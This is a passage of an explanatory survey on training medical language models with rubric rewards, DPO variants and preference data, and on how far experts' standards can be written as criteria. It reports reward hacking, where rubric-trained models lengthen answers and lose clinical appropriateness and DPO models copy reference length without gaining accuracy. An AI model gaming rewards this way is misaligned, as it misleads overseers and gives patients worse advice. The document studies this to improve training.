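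These are large gains for a 32-billion-parameter model, but the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, with rubrics written in the same way. The answers also grew to the length limit and became less concise and readable. Since only 8% of HealthBench's criteria concern communication, a model can gain more by adding content than it loses by being hard to read.

### Can good advice make up for dangerous advice?

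A and C tie because the score is a weighted sum, so points earned on any criterion can offset points lost on any other. Turning the negative criterion into a positive one would not break the tie. If avoiding the tablets earned 6 points, A and C would both score 15/21. A larger penalty would separate them here, but in a longer rubric C could offset it with points from other criteria. With 40 positive points available, an answer that earned them all and lost 10 for dangerous advice would still score 0.75.

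A hard veto removes this compensation by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails a critical criterion. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, applies a veto to every criterion marked safety-critical. Models in this environment routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria but score zero because the one they failed was safety-critical. If the tablets triggered a veto, C's reward would be 0, and the advantages would become +1.41 for A, +0.16 for D, −0.16 for B and −1.41 for C.

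Some developers use softer versions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise uses the usual weighted sum. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, groups criteria into dimensions and gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule in it. The other dimensions still count, so the agent can recover some of the reward.

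A veto can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all four sampled answers break the critical rule, they all score zero, so no answer is above average and GRPO cannot favor the one that came closest. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the judge misread "never take a relative's heart tablets" as a suggestion to take them, an excellent answer would score zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its points. In the chest-tightness rubric, one group worth 15 points might contain the criteria for prompt assessment, emergency signs and not suggesting the tablets. The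 other three criteria would form a second group worth 6. Answer A would then score 15/21 = 0.71, and C would score 6/21 = 0.29. A drawback is that B and D would both score zero, although D's advice is safer than B's.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, changing how the points were combined. Another model then gave the answers two scores. "Coverage" uses the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, and "appropriateness" uses the consensus criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

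| How the reward combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge gives one mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. The model can earn as much for mentioning that a patient should drink water as for correctly judging urgency, which is much harder. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording.

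The results don't clearly support strict vetoes, though, because a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group of criteria did about as well, scoring 36.3 for appropriateness. Putting all the criteria into one group gave 36.9, but coverage was lower, and every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers. Not giving each criterion its own point value seems to help. All the trained versions in the table also scored lower than the untrained model on appropriateness, the measure closest to clinical judgement. SFT on RubricHub's answers raised this small model's appropriateness to 66.3, so imitating good answers worked better for it than any of the rubric rewards.

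Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, also avoid a single total. They train on one kind of criterion at a time, for example completeness and then accuracy, so that a high completeness score cannot offset poor accuracy. On HealthBench, this scored 0.011 to 0.026 higher than the weighted sum for all four model sizes. They attribute the gain partly to the wider spread of rewards when different kinds of criteria are not averaged together. However, GRPO divides by the spread, so a narrower spread does not by itself make the updates weaker. Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and the order of the stages affected the results.

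Even in a weighted sum, a criterion's influence can differ from its written weight if the judge gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the influence is then the weight multiplied by the criterion's "gain", the average difference between the judge's scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. Suppose the gain is 0.9 for listing emergency signs, which the judge detects easily, but 0.5 for urging prompt assessment, which it detects less reliably. The emergency signs then have an influence of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and urging assessment has 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which reverses the physician's priorities.

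Fan and colleagues found that limiting extreme scores worked better than rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. With rescaling, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling an uncertain criterion also magnifies the judge's errors on it.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 science questions in addition to their 20,000 medical ones, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The dosing formula gives 780 mEq (a measure of the amount of a dissolved salt), but the recommended starting dose in the reference answer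 is about 150 mEq, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric lists both the formula and the 150 mEq dose as essential.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. In the simplest baseline, the judge saw only the question and the answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. In another, it also saw the reference answer. The best rubric method beat the simplest baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The science result is useful evidence because the test has fixed correct answers and no rubric.

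A further experiment, trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the improvement came from:

| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives a mark without a rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Judge gives a mark using a rubric** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric was given the reference answer. A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. A developer can therefore get much of the apparent advantage of rubrics over the simplest baseline by just showing the judge a good answer. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as the synthetic ones based on reference answers, so it seems expert knowledge can enter training through the answer as well as through the criteria.

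Generic rubrics did worse than instance-specific ones. One of the four generic criteria was that the answer contains correct information. Applying this criterion to the bicarbonate question requires knowing the safe dose. The instance-specific rubric includes that dose, so the judge only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq. Generic criteria also don't cover mistakes typical of a particular question, such as giving all 780 mEq at once.

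Gunjal and colleagues also compared adding up the points with asking the judge for one overall mark. For the sum, they set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Letting the judge weigh the criteria gave the best results overall. The judge could take the danger of heart tablets into account and mark C well below A, even if the physician had set the penalty too low. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same advantage in medicine and dialogue, but a much smaller one in science. The science criteria require full derivations, and a long list may be too much for a judge to weigh at once.

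The disadvantage is that the judge's own priorities then affect the reward, and a hospital cannot check them the way it can check a sum. Labels that mark criteria as essential or optional may not restrain the judge much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Rubrics help more when the judge is weaker. With the small Qwen-7B-Instruct as judge, training reached 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it reached 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% without. A hospital that must run its own small judge to keep patient data private would therefore have more reason to write detailed rubrics.

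### Criteria that work for more than one question

Writing a rubric for every question is expensive. Health-SCORE's 29 general criteria are meant to reduce that cost. Two experts reviewed them in several weeks.

Training uses only the criteria relevant to each question, 11.5 on average, and a judge checks the answer against them. The answer gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion it meets. Yang and colleagues used the normalised total as the reward when training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GRPO, and tested the trained models with physicians' rubrics.

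On HealthBench's tasks with clinical data, such as writing up patient notes, Qwen3-8B scored 0.34 with Health-SCORE, 0.32 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and 0.28 with a single instruction to follow the user's request. Rewards from the physicians' rubrics gave results similar to Health-SCORE's. In one example, a parent asked for a clinical note on a child's ear infection. The original Qwen3-32B added signs of infection that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. After training, it kept to what the parent had said and scored 0.82.

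The models also did well on unfamiliar data. Health-SCORE gave better results than the other rewards on CSEDB for both model sizes, and it helped on HealthBench Hard, especially for the larger model. CSEDB is again the stronger test, because its questions come from Chinese clinical scenarios in 26 medical departments, and other physicians wrote its rubrics, which focus on safety and effectiveness.

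Models scored much higher on CSEDB with selected criteria than with all 29. Qwen3-8B scored 0.42 with the selected criteria and 0.26 with the full set, while the larger model scored 0.48 and 0.39. But Yang and colleagues also put the criteria in the prompt during training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

Reusable criteria cannot include the details that made the bicarbonate rubric useful. One of the 29 criteria is whether an answer follows the latest guidelines, so the judge has to know what those are. Another limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the criteria have equal weight. An answer loses one point for harmful advice and fails to earn one if it is too long, so the heart tablets would lower answer C's score no more than a few unnecessary paragraphs would.

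## How does a model learn preferences that nobody wrote down?

To write a rubric, someone has to decide what a good answer contains, but preference pairs only require someone to choose between two answers. A physician might read two answers about chest tightness, pick one, and move on to the next pair. To train a model on that choice, a developer needs a formula that connects the choice to numbers a computer can adjust.

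### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, people choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if it is one point ahead and 95% of the time if it is three points ahead. The model therefore allows for some physicians choosing B. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

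Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the physicians' choices:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here *x* is the question, *y_w* is the preferred answer (the winner), *y_l* is the rejected one (the loser) and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

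Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

### Leaving out the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution. For any reward *r*, the best model is

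π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and π_ref is the same probability under the starting model. The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

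r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers are to the same question, so both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, and it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chest-tightness example |
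|---|---|---|
| x | The question | "Can it wait three weeks?" |
| y_w, y_l | The preferred and rejected answers | A and B |
| π_θ | The model in training, with weights θ | Changes with each update |
| π_ref | A frozen copy of the starting model | Stays the same |
| β | How strongly training holds the model to its starting point | 0.1 |
| σ | The logistic function | Turns the margin into a probability |

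The computer averages this loss over all the pairs and adjusts θ to reduce it. The developer does not have to sample new answers during training.

A clinic may have thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers instead of preferences between pairs of answers. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on such ratings and matched or beat DPO's performance with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

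### One update on the chest-tightness pair

At the start, the model in training is identical to the frozen copy, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The predicted chance that the physician prefers A is therefore σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose an update brings the log-ratio to +2 for A and −1 for B. Answer A is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and B is a little over a third as probable. With β = 0.1:

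- margin = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3
- predicted preference for A = σ(0.3) = 0.574
- loss = −log 0.574 = 0.554

DPO gives this pair less weight in the next update because it scales each update by the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order gets a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

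The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for A and −4 for B would also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, even though the model would be less likely to write A than before training.

The calculation uses only four probabilities, β and the label "A", so it does not include the physician's reason for choosing A. Every number would be the same if she had chosen A because it was short or because it agreed with something she already believed.

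### Which words get the credit?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The loss is 0.554 whether answer A's log-ratio of +2 comes mostly from the sentence about calling an ambulance or mostly from a habit of writing short sentences.

In medicine, a single word can decide whether an answer is correct. For example, two chest X-ray reports may differ only in whether they place a shadow in the left or the right lung. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) notes that real reports mix such differences with clinically meaningless variations in wording, and argues that plain DPO fails to pick out the clinically important ones.

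*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compares how much reward three versions of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, give to medical words. One version was trained with DPO, one with MMedPO, which gives clinically important pairs more weight but still scores each answer as a whole, and one with the researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO. All three scored the same chest X-ray reports. A separate program tagged the medical words in each report, such as findings, body parts and measurements, and the researchers recorded which version gave those words the highest reward. By chance, each version would come first on a third of the reports.

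| Share of correct reports on which the version came first | Medical words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.0% | 36.2% |
| MMedPO | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| FIRE-MPO | 59.0% | 30.4% |

They also scored reports containing clinical errors, ranking highest the version that penalised the wrong medical words most. DPO ranked first on 16.5% of these reports.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues conclude that DPO places little of its reward on the phrases that decide clinical correctness. However, the 14% is how often DPO ranked first on medical words, not the share of its reward that those words receive. One of the competitors was designed to reward exactly these words, which left fewer first places for the other two methods. Still, DPO came first on medical words only about half as often as MMedPO, while it was slightly ahead of both competitors on the rest of the text.

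The same study found that the way developers build medical preference pairs makes the problem worse. Asking experts to choose is expensive, so developers often use a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and a model's answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while models write long explanations. When trained on such pairs with DPO, the model learned to copy the length of the references. It got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve, which is a form of reward hacking. In one example, the original model correctly answered that the costophrenic angles (the corners between the ribs and the diaphragm, where fluid can collect) were preserved and explained what that meant, but after DPO it answered only "No".

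### Pairs that differ in one thing

FIRE-MPO makes preference pairs that differ only in clinical content. A language model uses the reference answer to replace only the medically wrong words in an answer from the model being trained. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. If the original was already right, the language model inserts a plausible error to make the rejected answer. The loss counts only the words that differ.

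For the chest-tightness question, a developer could pair answer A with a copy that recommends an assessment "at your next check-up". Both answers would have the same length and tone and list the same emergency signs, so a physician could only choose between them based on the timing.

FIRE-MPO adds two more parts. It shows the model a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference, which penalises correct answers that the image no longer supports. It also penalises the model for moving its word-by-word probabilities too far from the starting model's. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about medical images and one set of X-ray reports:

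| Average score | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| FIRE-MPO | 69.7 | 67.4 |

RRPO, an earlier method that also rewards only the words that differ, achieved most of the improvement over DPO. The noisy images contributed little, since HuatuoGPT-Vision averaged 69.3 without them. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the score on X-ray reports from 80.7 to 58.4, probably because a reward based on a few words leaves the rest of the answer unconstrained.

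Better pairs also helped ordinary DPO. On SLAKE, one of the image-question sets, switching from reference-style pairs to minimally edited ones raised DPO's score from 62.0 to 64.3. FIRE-MPO's own loss reached 68.1 with the same edited pairs. All of these tests were in radiology, where a reference answer can show which words to correct, but no such reference exists for judging whether an answer is too reassuring.

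### Learning the wording, or learning noise

DPO can also tie a preference to particular words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared a separate reward model with the reward that DPO calculates from the language model's own probabilities. After training on pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed, both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate reward model was still right every time, but DPO's reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made DPO's reward favor paraphrases of the rejected answers.

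One explanation is that different wordings compete for probability. Training that makes "call an ambulance" more probable at some point in an answer can make "phone 999" less probable there, although both give the patient the same advice. A separate reward model instead scores the answer using the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

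The test was deliberately simple, with only four preferred and four rejected answers. On ordinary chat data, separate reward models again did better than DPO's reward on paraphrased and translated answers, but DPO's reward did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A hospital whose physicians all use the same standard phrases should therefore test its model on questions and answers that are worded differently.

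DPO can fit random preference labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) replaced each training label in a dataset of human preferences with the result of a coin flip. They then trained a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, with DPO and trained a separate reward model from the same starting point. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, which means it had memorised nearly all the random labels, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. On new pairs with the real labels, DPO's loss rose well above its starting level, while the reward model's again stayed near the level of guessing.

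Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's greater flexibility. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 weights and gives each answer one number. DPO works through the language model's output layer, which has about 103 million weights and can adjust the probability of every token separately. The random-label runs used three passes through the data and a learning rate ten times that of the study's other DPO runs, so they show what DPO can memorise more than what it normally does. Even so, a low training loss is poor evidence that a model has learned what physicians care about. The developer has to check the model's predictions on pairs left out of training.

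Real preference data contains some noise, partly because physicians often disagree, as they did when grading HealthBench answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping 30% of the labels in a controlled dataset. The average win rate of a DPO-trained model, as graded by a reward model, fell from 63% to 49%. Their method, DP3O, first trains a different reward model on the same pairs and then uses its predicted probabilities alongside the original labels. If the label favors answer A but the reward model gives A only a 60% chance of winning, DP3O pushes the language model less strongly towards A than the label alone would. Its win rate was 68% with the clean labels and 60% with the noisy ones. DP3O gives up some of DPO's simplicity, and training took about 1.6 hours instead of 0.9.

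### What DPO has added to medical models

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2, on four kinds of task:

- **Classification:** decide whether a passage describes a urinary tract infection or only white blood cells in the urine.
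- **Reasoning:** answer medical exam questions on diagnosis and treatment, without being given the options.
- **Summarisation:** condense a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences for a physician.
- **Triage:** decide whether a patient's message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

The scores below are for the original model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO. A perfect F1 score is 1.

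| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarisation (1 to 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Triage: who replies (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

Mistral scored 0.66 with DPO on choosing who replies, higher than with SFT. The study reports the SFT score as 0.52 in its abstract and 0.58 in its results section.

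DPO did not improve classification, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score, or Mistral's judgements of urgency. Its improvements over SFT elsewhere were statistically significant, and the largest was in deciding who should reply. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, which is enough when the rule is clear, while DPO's examples of wrong answers help the model recognise subtler patterns.

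That explanation does not fit triage very well. There are only two labels, so if "physician" is right, "medical assistant" must be wrong, and the rejected answer adds no information. The benefit must come from how DPO uses the example. SFT makes the right label more probable, whereas DPO directly widens the gap between its probability and that of the wrong label.

The summarisation result is weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, while Llama 2 wrote the rejected summaries. A model could therefore have raised its rating by writing more like GPT-4 without becoming more useful to a physician.

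Each task had fewer than 5,000 training examples, and one graphics processor was enough, although DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) used only 200 annotated notes to train models to extract information from clinical text. SFT helped the models find more of the relevant items, and DPO then restored their precision by contrasting their errors with the correct annotations. DPO may do less for very small models. In *MedLLM* (2026), a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, it sharply widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers but barely changed the model's accuracy.

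In these projects, the rejected answers were mostly wrong options, mistakes or a weaker model's output. Hardly any came from a clinician choosing between two plausible answers. The results show that DPO can be useful for training on known right and wrong answers, but they don't test whether it can learn a physician's tacit preferences.

### Nine versions of DPO on medical images

The evidence is less favourable for models that interpret medical images. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine variants of DPO. In some variants, GPT-4o inserted false findings into a correct answer to create the rejected answer. Others contrasted the original image with a noisy or cropped copy. The researchers also trained each model with SFT for comparison.

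The table shows changes from the original models in percentage points. Completeness is the share of statements in an expert's caption or report that also appear in the model's version.

| | Accuracy on image questions | Completeness of captions | Completeness of X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, SFT | +2.3 | +0.6 | −4.9 |
| LLaVA-Med, DPO variants | +0.3 to +3.3 | −0.9 to +3.1 | −5.0 to +2.5 |
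| HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT | +2.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, DPO variants | +0.5 to +4.1 | −0.6 to +2.1 | −0.3 to +1.0 |

Every DPO variant improved accuracy on the questions, but SFT achieved similar gains, so extra training of any kind may account for much of the benefit. No variant was consistently best at writing. The variant that improved LLaVA-Med's captions most, by 3.1 points, made its X-ray reports 4.8 points less complete. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

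DPO did better in an expert review. Two experts examined 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. The original model severely misread the image in 82.5% of captions, compared with 85% after SFT. The DPO variant with GPT-4o's false findings reduced the rate to 50%, though minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%. In X-ray reports, severe misreadings fell from 82.5% to 57.5% with DPO and to 77.5% with SFT. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the automatic scores missed a real advantage of DPO. The DPO model still severely misread about half of the images, so it is far from usable in a clinic.

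Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around four mistakes that the experts had seen repeatedly: confusing one type of image with another, confusing left and right, naming the wrong body part, and giving too vague a location. GPT-4o made each rejected answer by changing only the relevant word, for example from "right" to "left". With the ordinary DPO loss and the same number of training examples, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the questions reached 45.5%, compared with 41.0% for SFT and 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier variants. Accuracy on questions that required a precise location rose from 10.0% to 20.8%.

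The gain came from choosing how the two answers would differ. To make that choice, the researchers had to identify the mistakes, name them and list keywords for each, which is much of the work of writing criteria.

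## How much of an expert's standard can be written down, and in which fields?

A radiologist can say that confusing left and right is a mistake, and a developer can build a criterion or a set of preference pairs from that. The radiologist may find it much harder to say why one of two accurate reports is more useful to a surgeon. If experts cannot state a large part of their standard, even careful written criteria will leave that part out.

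### Unwritten or unwritable?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of tacit knowledge in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished two sources of it. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from using one's body, as when a surgeon knows how hard to pull on a stitch. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. Collins and Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. No fixed set of rules would work for long, because people keep changing what counts as genuine.

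On this view, even a written rule depends on unwritten knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

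A criterion may be missing from a rubric because nobody has thought of it yet. The cardiologist's rubric for chest tightness, for example, had no criterion about answer B's soothing tone. Once someone notices the omission, they can add "does not reassure the patient in a way that could delay an assessment".

If some criteria are merely missing, a longer search should close the gap between what the criteria predict and what people choose. But some of that gap should remain, however many criteria one adds, if part of the standard is tacit.

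### Programs, criteria and a model trained on the texts

Spangher and colleagues carried out that search in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humour. They gathered 317 million judgements that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project's maintainers merged and which stories readers voted up. The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, but only 28 have a measured gap.

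For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting people's decisions. One of them, the programs-only model, uses only the output of computer programs. For code, these programs include ones that run a project's tests. The programs for stories are much cruder. The measure meant to capture plot structure is based on the story's length, its number of paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay common after the opening third. Only 17 of the study's 940 program measures verify anything about the text, and all 17 are for code. Nearly all the others are surface statistics such as length.

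The criteria model also receives marks on written criteria. A judge scores the text 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion, or records that the criterion does not apply. One criterion for stories is whether a reader stumbles when reading them aloud, and one for proofs is whether every inference is justified.

The full model is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and people's decisions about them, so nobody has to say what matters. Some versions are also given the criteria marks.

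This makes the full model a case of implicit specification. The criteria model is only partly explicit, because it learns the weight of each criterion from people's decisions. A rubric with points set by hand by a physician would probably predict less well.

The researchers scored all three by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They call the difference between the full model and the criteria model the articulability gap, and express it as a share of everything the full model can predict beyond guessing:

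gap = (AUC of full model − AUC of criteria model) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing community, the programs scored 0.609, the criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The gap between the criteria and the full model is 0.127, or 43% of the 0.292 by which the full model exceeds 0.5.

A model trained on raw text can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with quality. In a set of cartoon captions that the researchers left out of their main results, the finalists had curly quotation marks and the other entries had straight ones or none. A simple model told the two groups apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), mostly from this formatting. The researchers therefore looked for such clues in every task and removed or adjusted for them.

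### Estimating the value of criteria nobody has found

The researchers repeatedly showed language models texts whose success the current criteria had predicted wrongly and asked for new criteria. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. On a mathematics website where users can offer a bounty for a good answer, five rounds of this search cut the difference in AUC between the full model and the criteria from 0.085 to 0.048, which shows that many criteria had been missing.

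A search cannot show directly what it failed to find, so the researchers borrowed a method from ecology called capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and fishes again. If nearly every fish in the second catch has a mark, few remain unseen. Here the catch is a round of proposed criteria. The share of proposals in the last round that had never come up before, μ, indicates how much the search is still missing. The researchers use it to put an upper limit on the AUC that undiscovered criteria could add:

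undiscovered value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the AUC that the search has added so far. For the story votes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the criteria's AUC from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792. New criteria never ran out in any field, and about half of the proposals in many final rounds were new, but they had stopped improving the predictions.

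The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria early on. One rare but very valuable criterion would invalidate the formula, although for the story votes it would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of the search. The researchers also tested the formula by cutting searches short and checking whether the later rounds gained more than the formula's limit. The detailed results show that the limit held at 18 of 30 cut-off points, although a footnote in the same paper reports all 30. Most of the failures came early, and from the third round onwards the limit held at 13 of 16 points.

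For some tasks, the limit is too loose to settle the question. On the mathematics bounties, the limit is 0.073 and the remaining gap is 0.048, so undiscovered criteria could account for the whole gap. The same is true of the BBC's most-read articles, press releases that news outlets picked up, papers that a conference chose to highlight, and joke tweets that a television show's staff picked.

None of the other judges the researchers tried did noticeably better, and in peer review, rewriting the instructions for each judge added at most 0.05 to the AUC. It therefore seems less likely that the judge was applying good criteria badly.

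### The gap in each field

The medians and ranges below follow from the study's results for the 28 individual tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 8% | 0–28% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 9% | 5–26% |
| Journalism | 4 | 12% | 5–32% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 14% | 12–15% |
| Humour | 5 | 15% | 4–32% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 34% | 0–73% |
| Peer review | 3 | 39% | 36–42% |

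The introduction to Spangher and colleagues' paper groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where criteria capture only 61% to 85% of predictable preference, but the results section calls it highly articulable. The figures support the second description, because humour is at the 85% end of that range. Criteria miss about as much in humour as in law, and less than half as much as in creative writing. Much of a joke's success can be predicted from criteria such as how well it sets up a misdirection and then reveals it. Programs capture a median of only about 30% of what the full model can predict about humour.

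Peer review has the largest median gap, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests. Both models read only a paper's abstract and metadata. For accept-or-reject decisions, the researchers adjusted the full model for features they considered irrelevant, such as grammatical slips and a link to code. Its AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.654, below the criteria model's 0.668, so they do not treat this gap as established. The adjustment is harsh, since a careless paper can be both badly written and wrong. The gap for highlighted papers could close with more criteria, as noted above.

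That leaves citations, which measure attention as well as quality. Giving the criteria model data on whether the most similar papers had been highly cited closed 46% of the gap, because much of what the criteria lacked was information about the rest of the field.

The law figure also has a narrow basis, because both tasks concern public comments on proposed US regulations. One is about whether the agency responded to a comment, and the other is about whether it changed the rule. The researchers withdrew a third task, on patents, after finding a flaw in the data. The 14% is therefore weak evidence about contracts or legal advice.

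None of the tasks is medical, so the results offer at most a hint about medicine. Gaps averaged 13% when people judged an answer to a stated problem and 30% when they judged a whole composition, such as a story or a paper. A reply to a patient's question is more like an answer on a coding website than a short story, which would suggest a small gap. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. Also, someone who accepts an answer about code can run it immediately, while a physician may never learn whether the patient with chest tightness took the advice.

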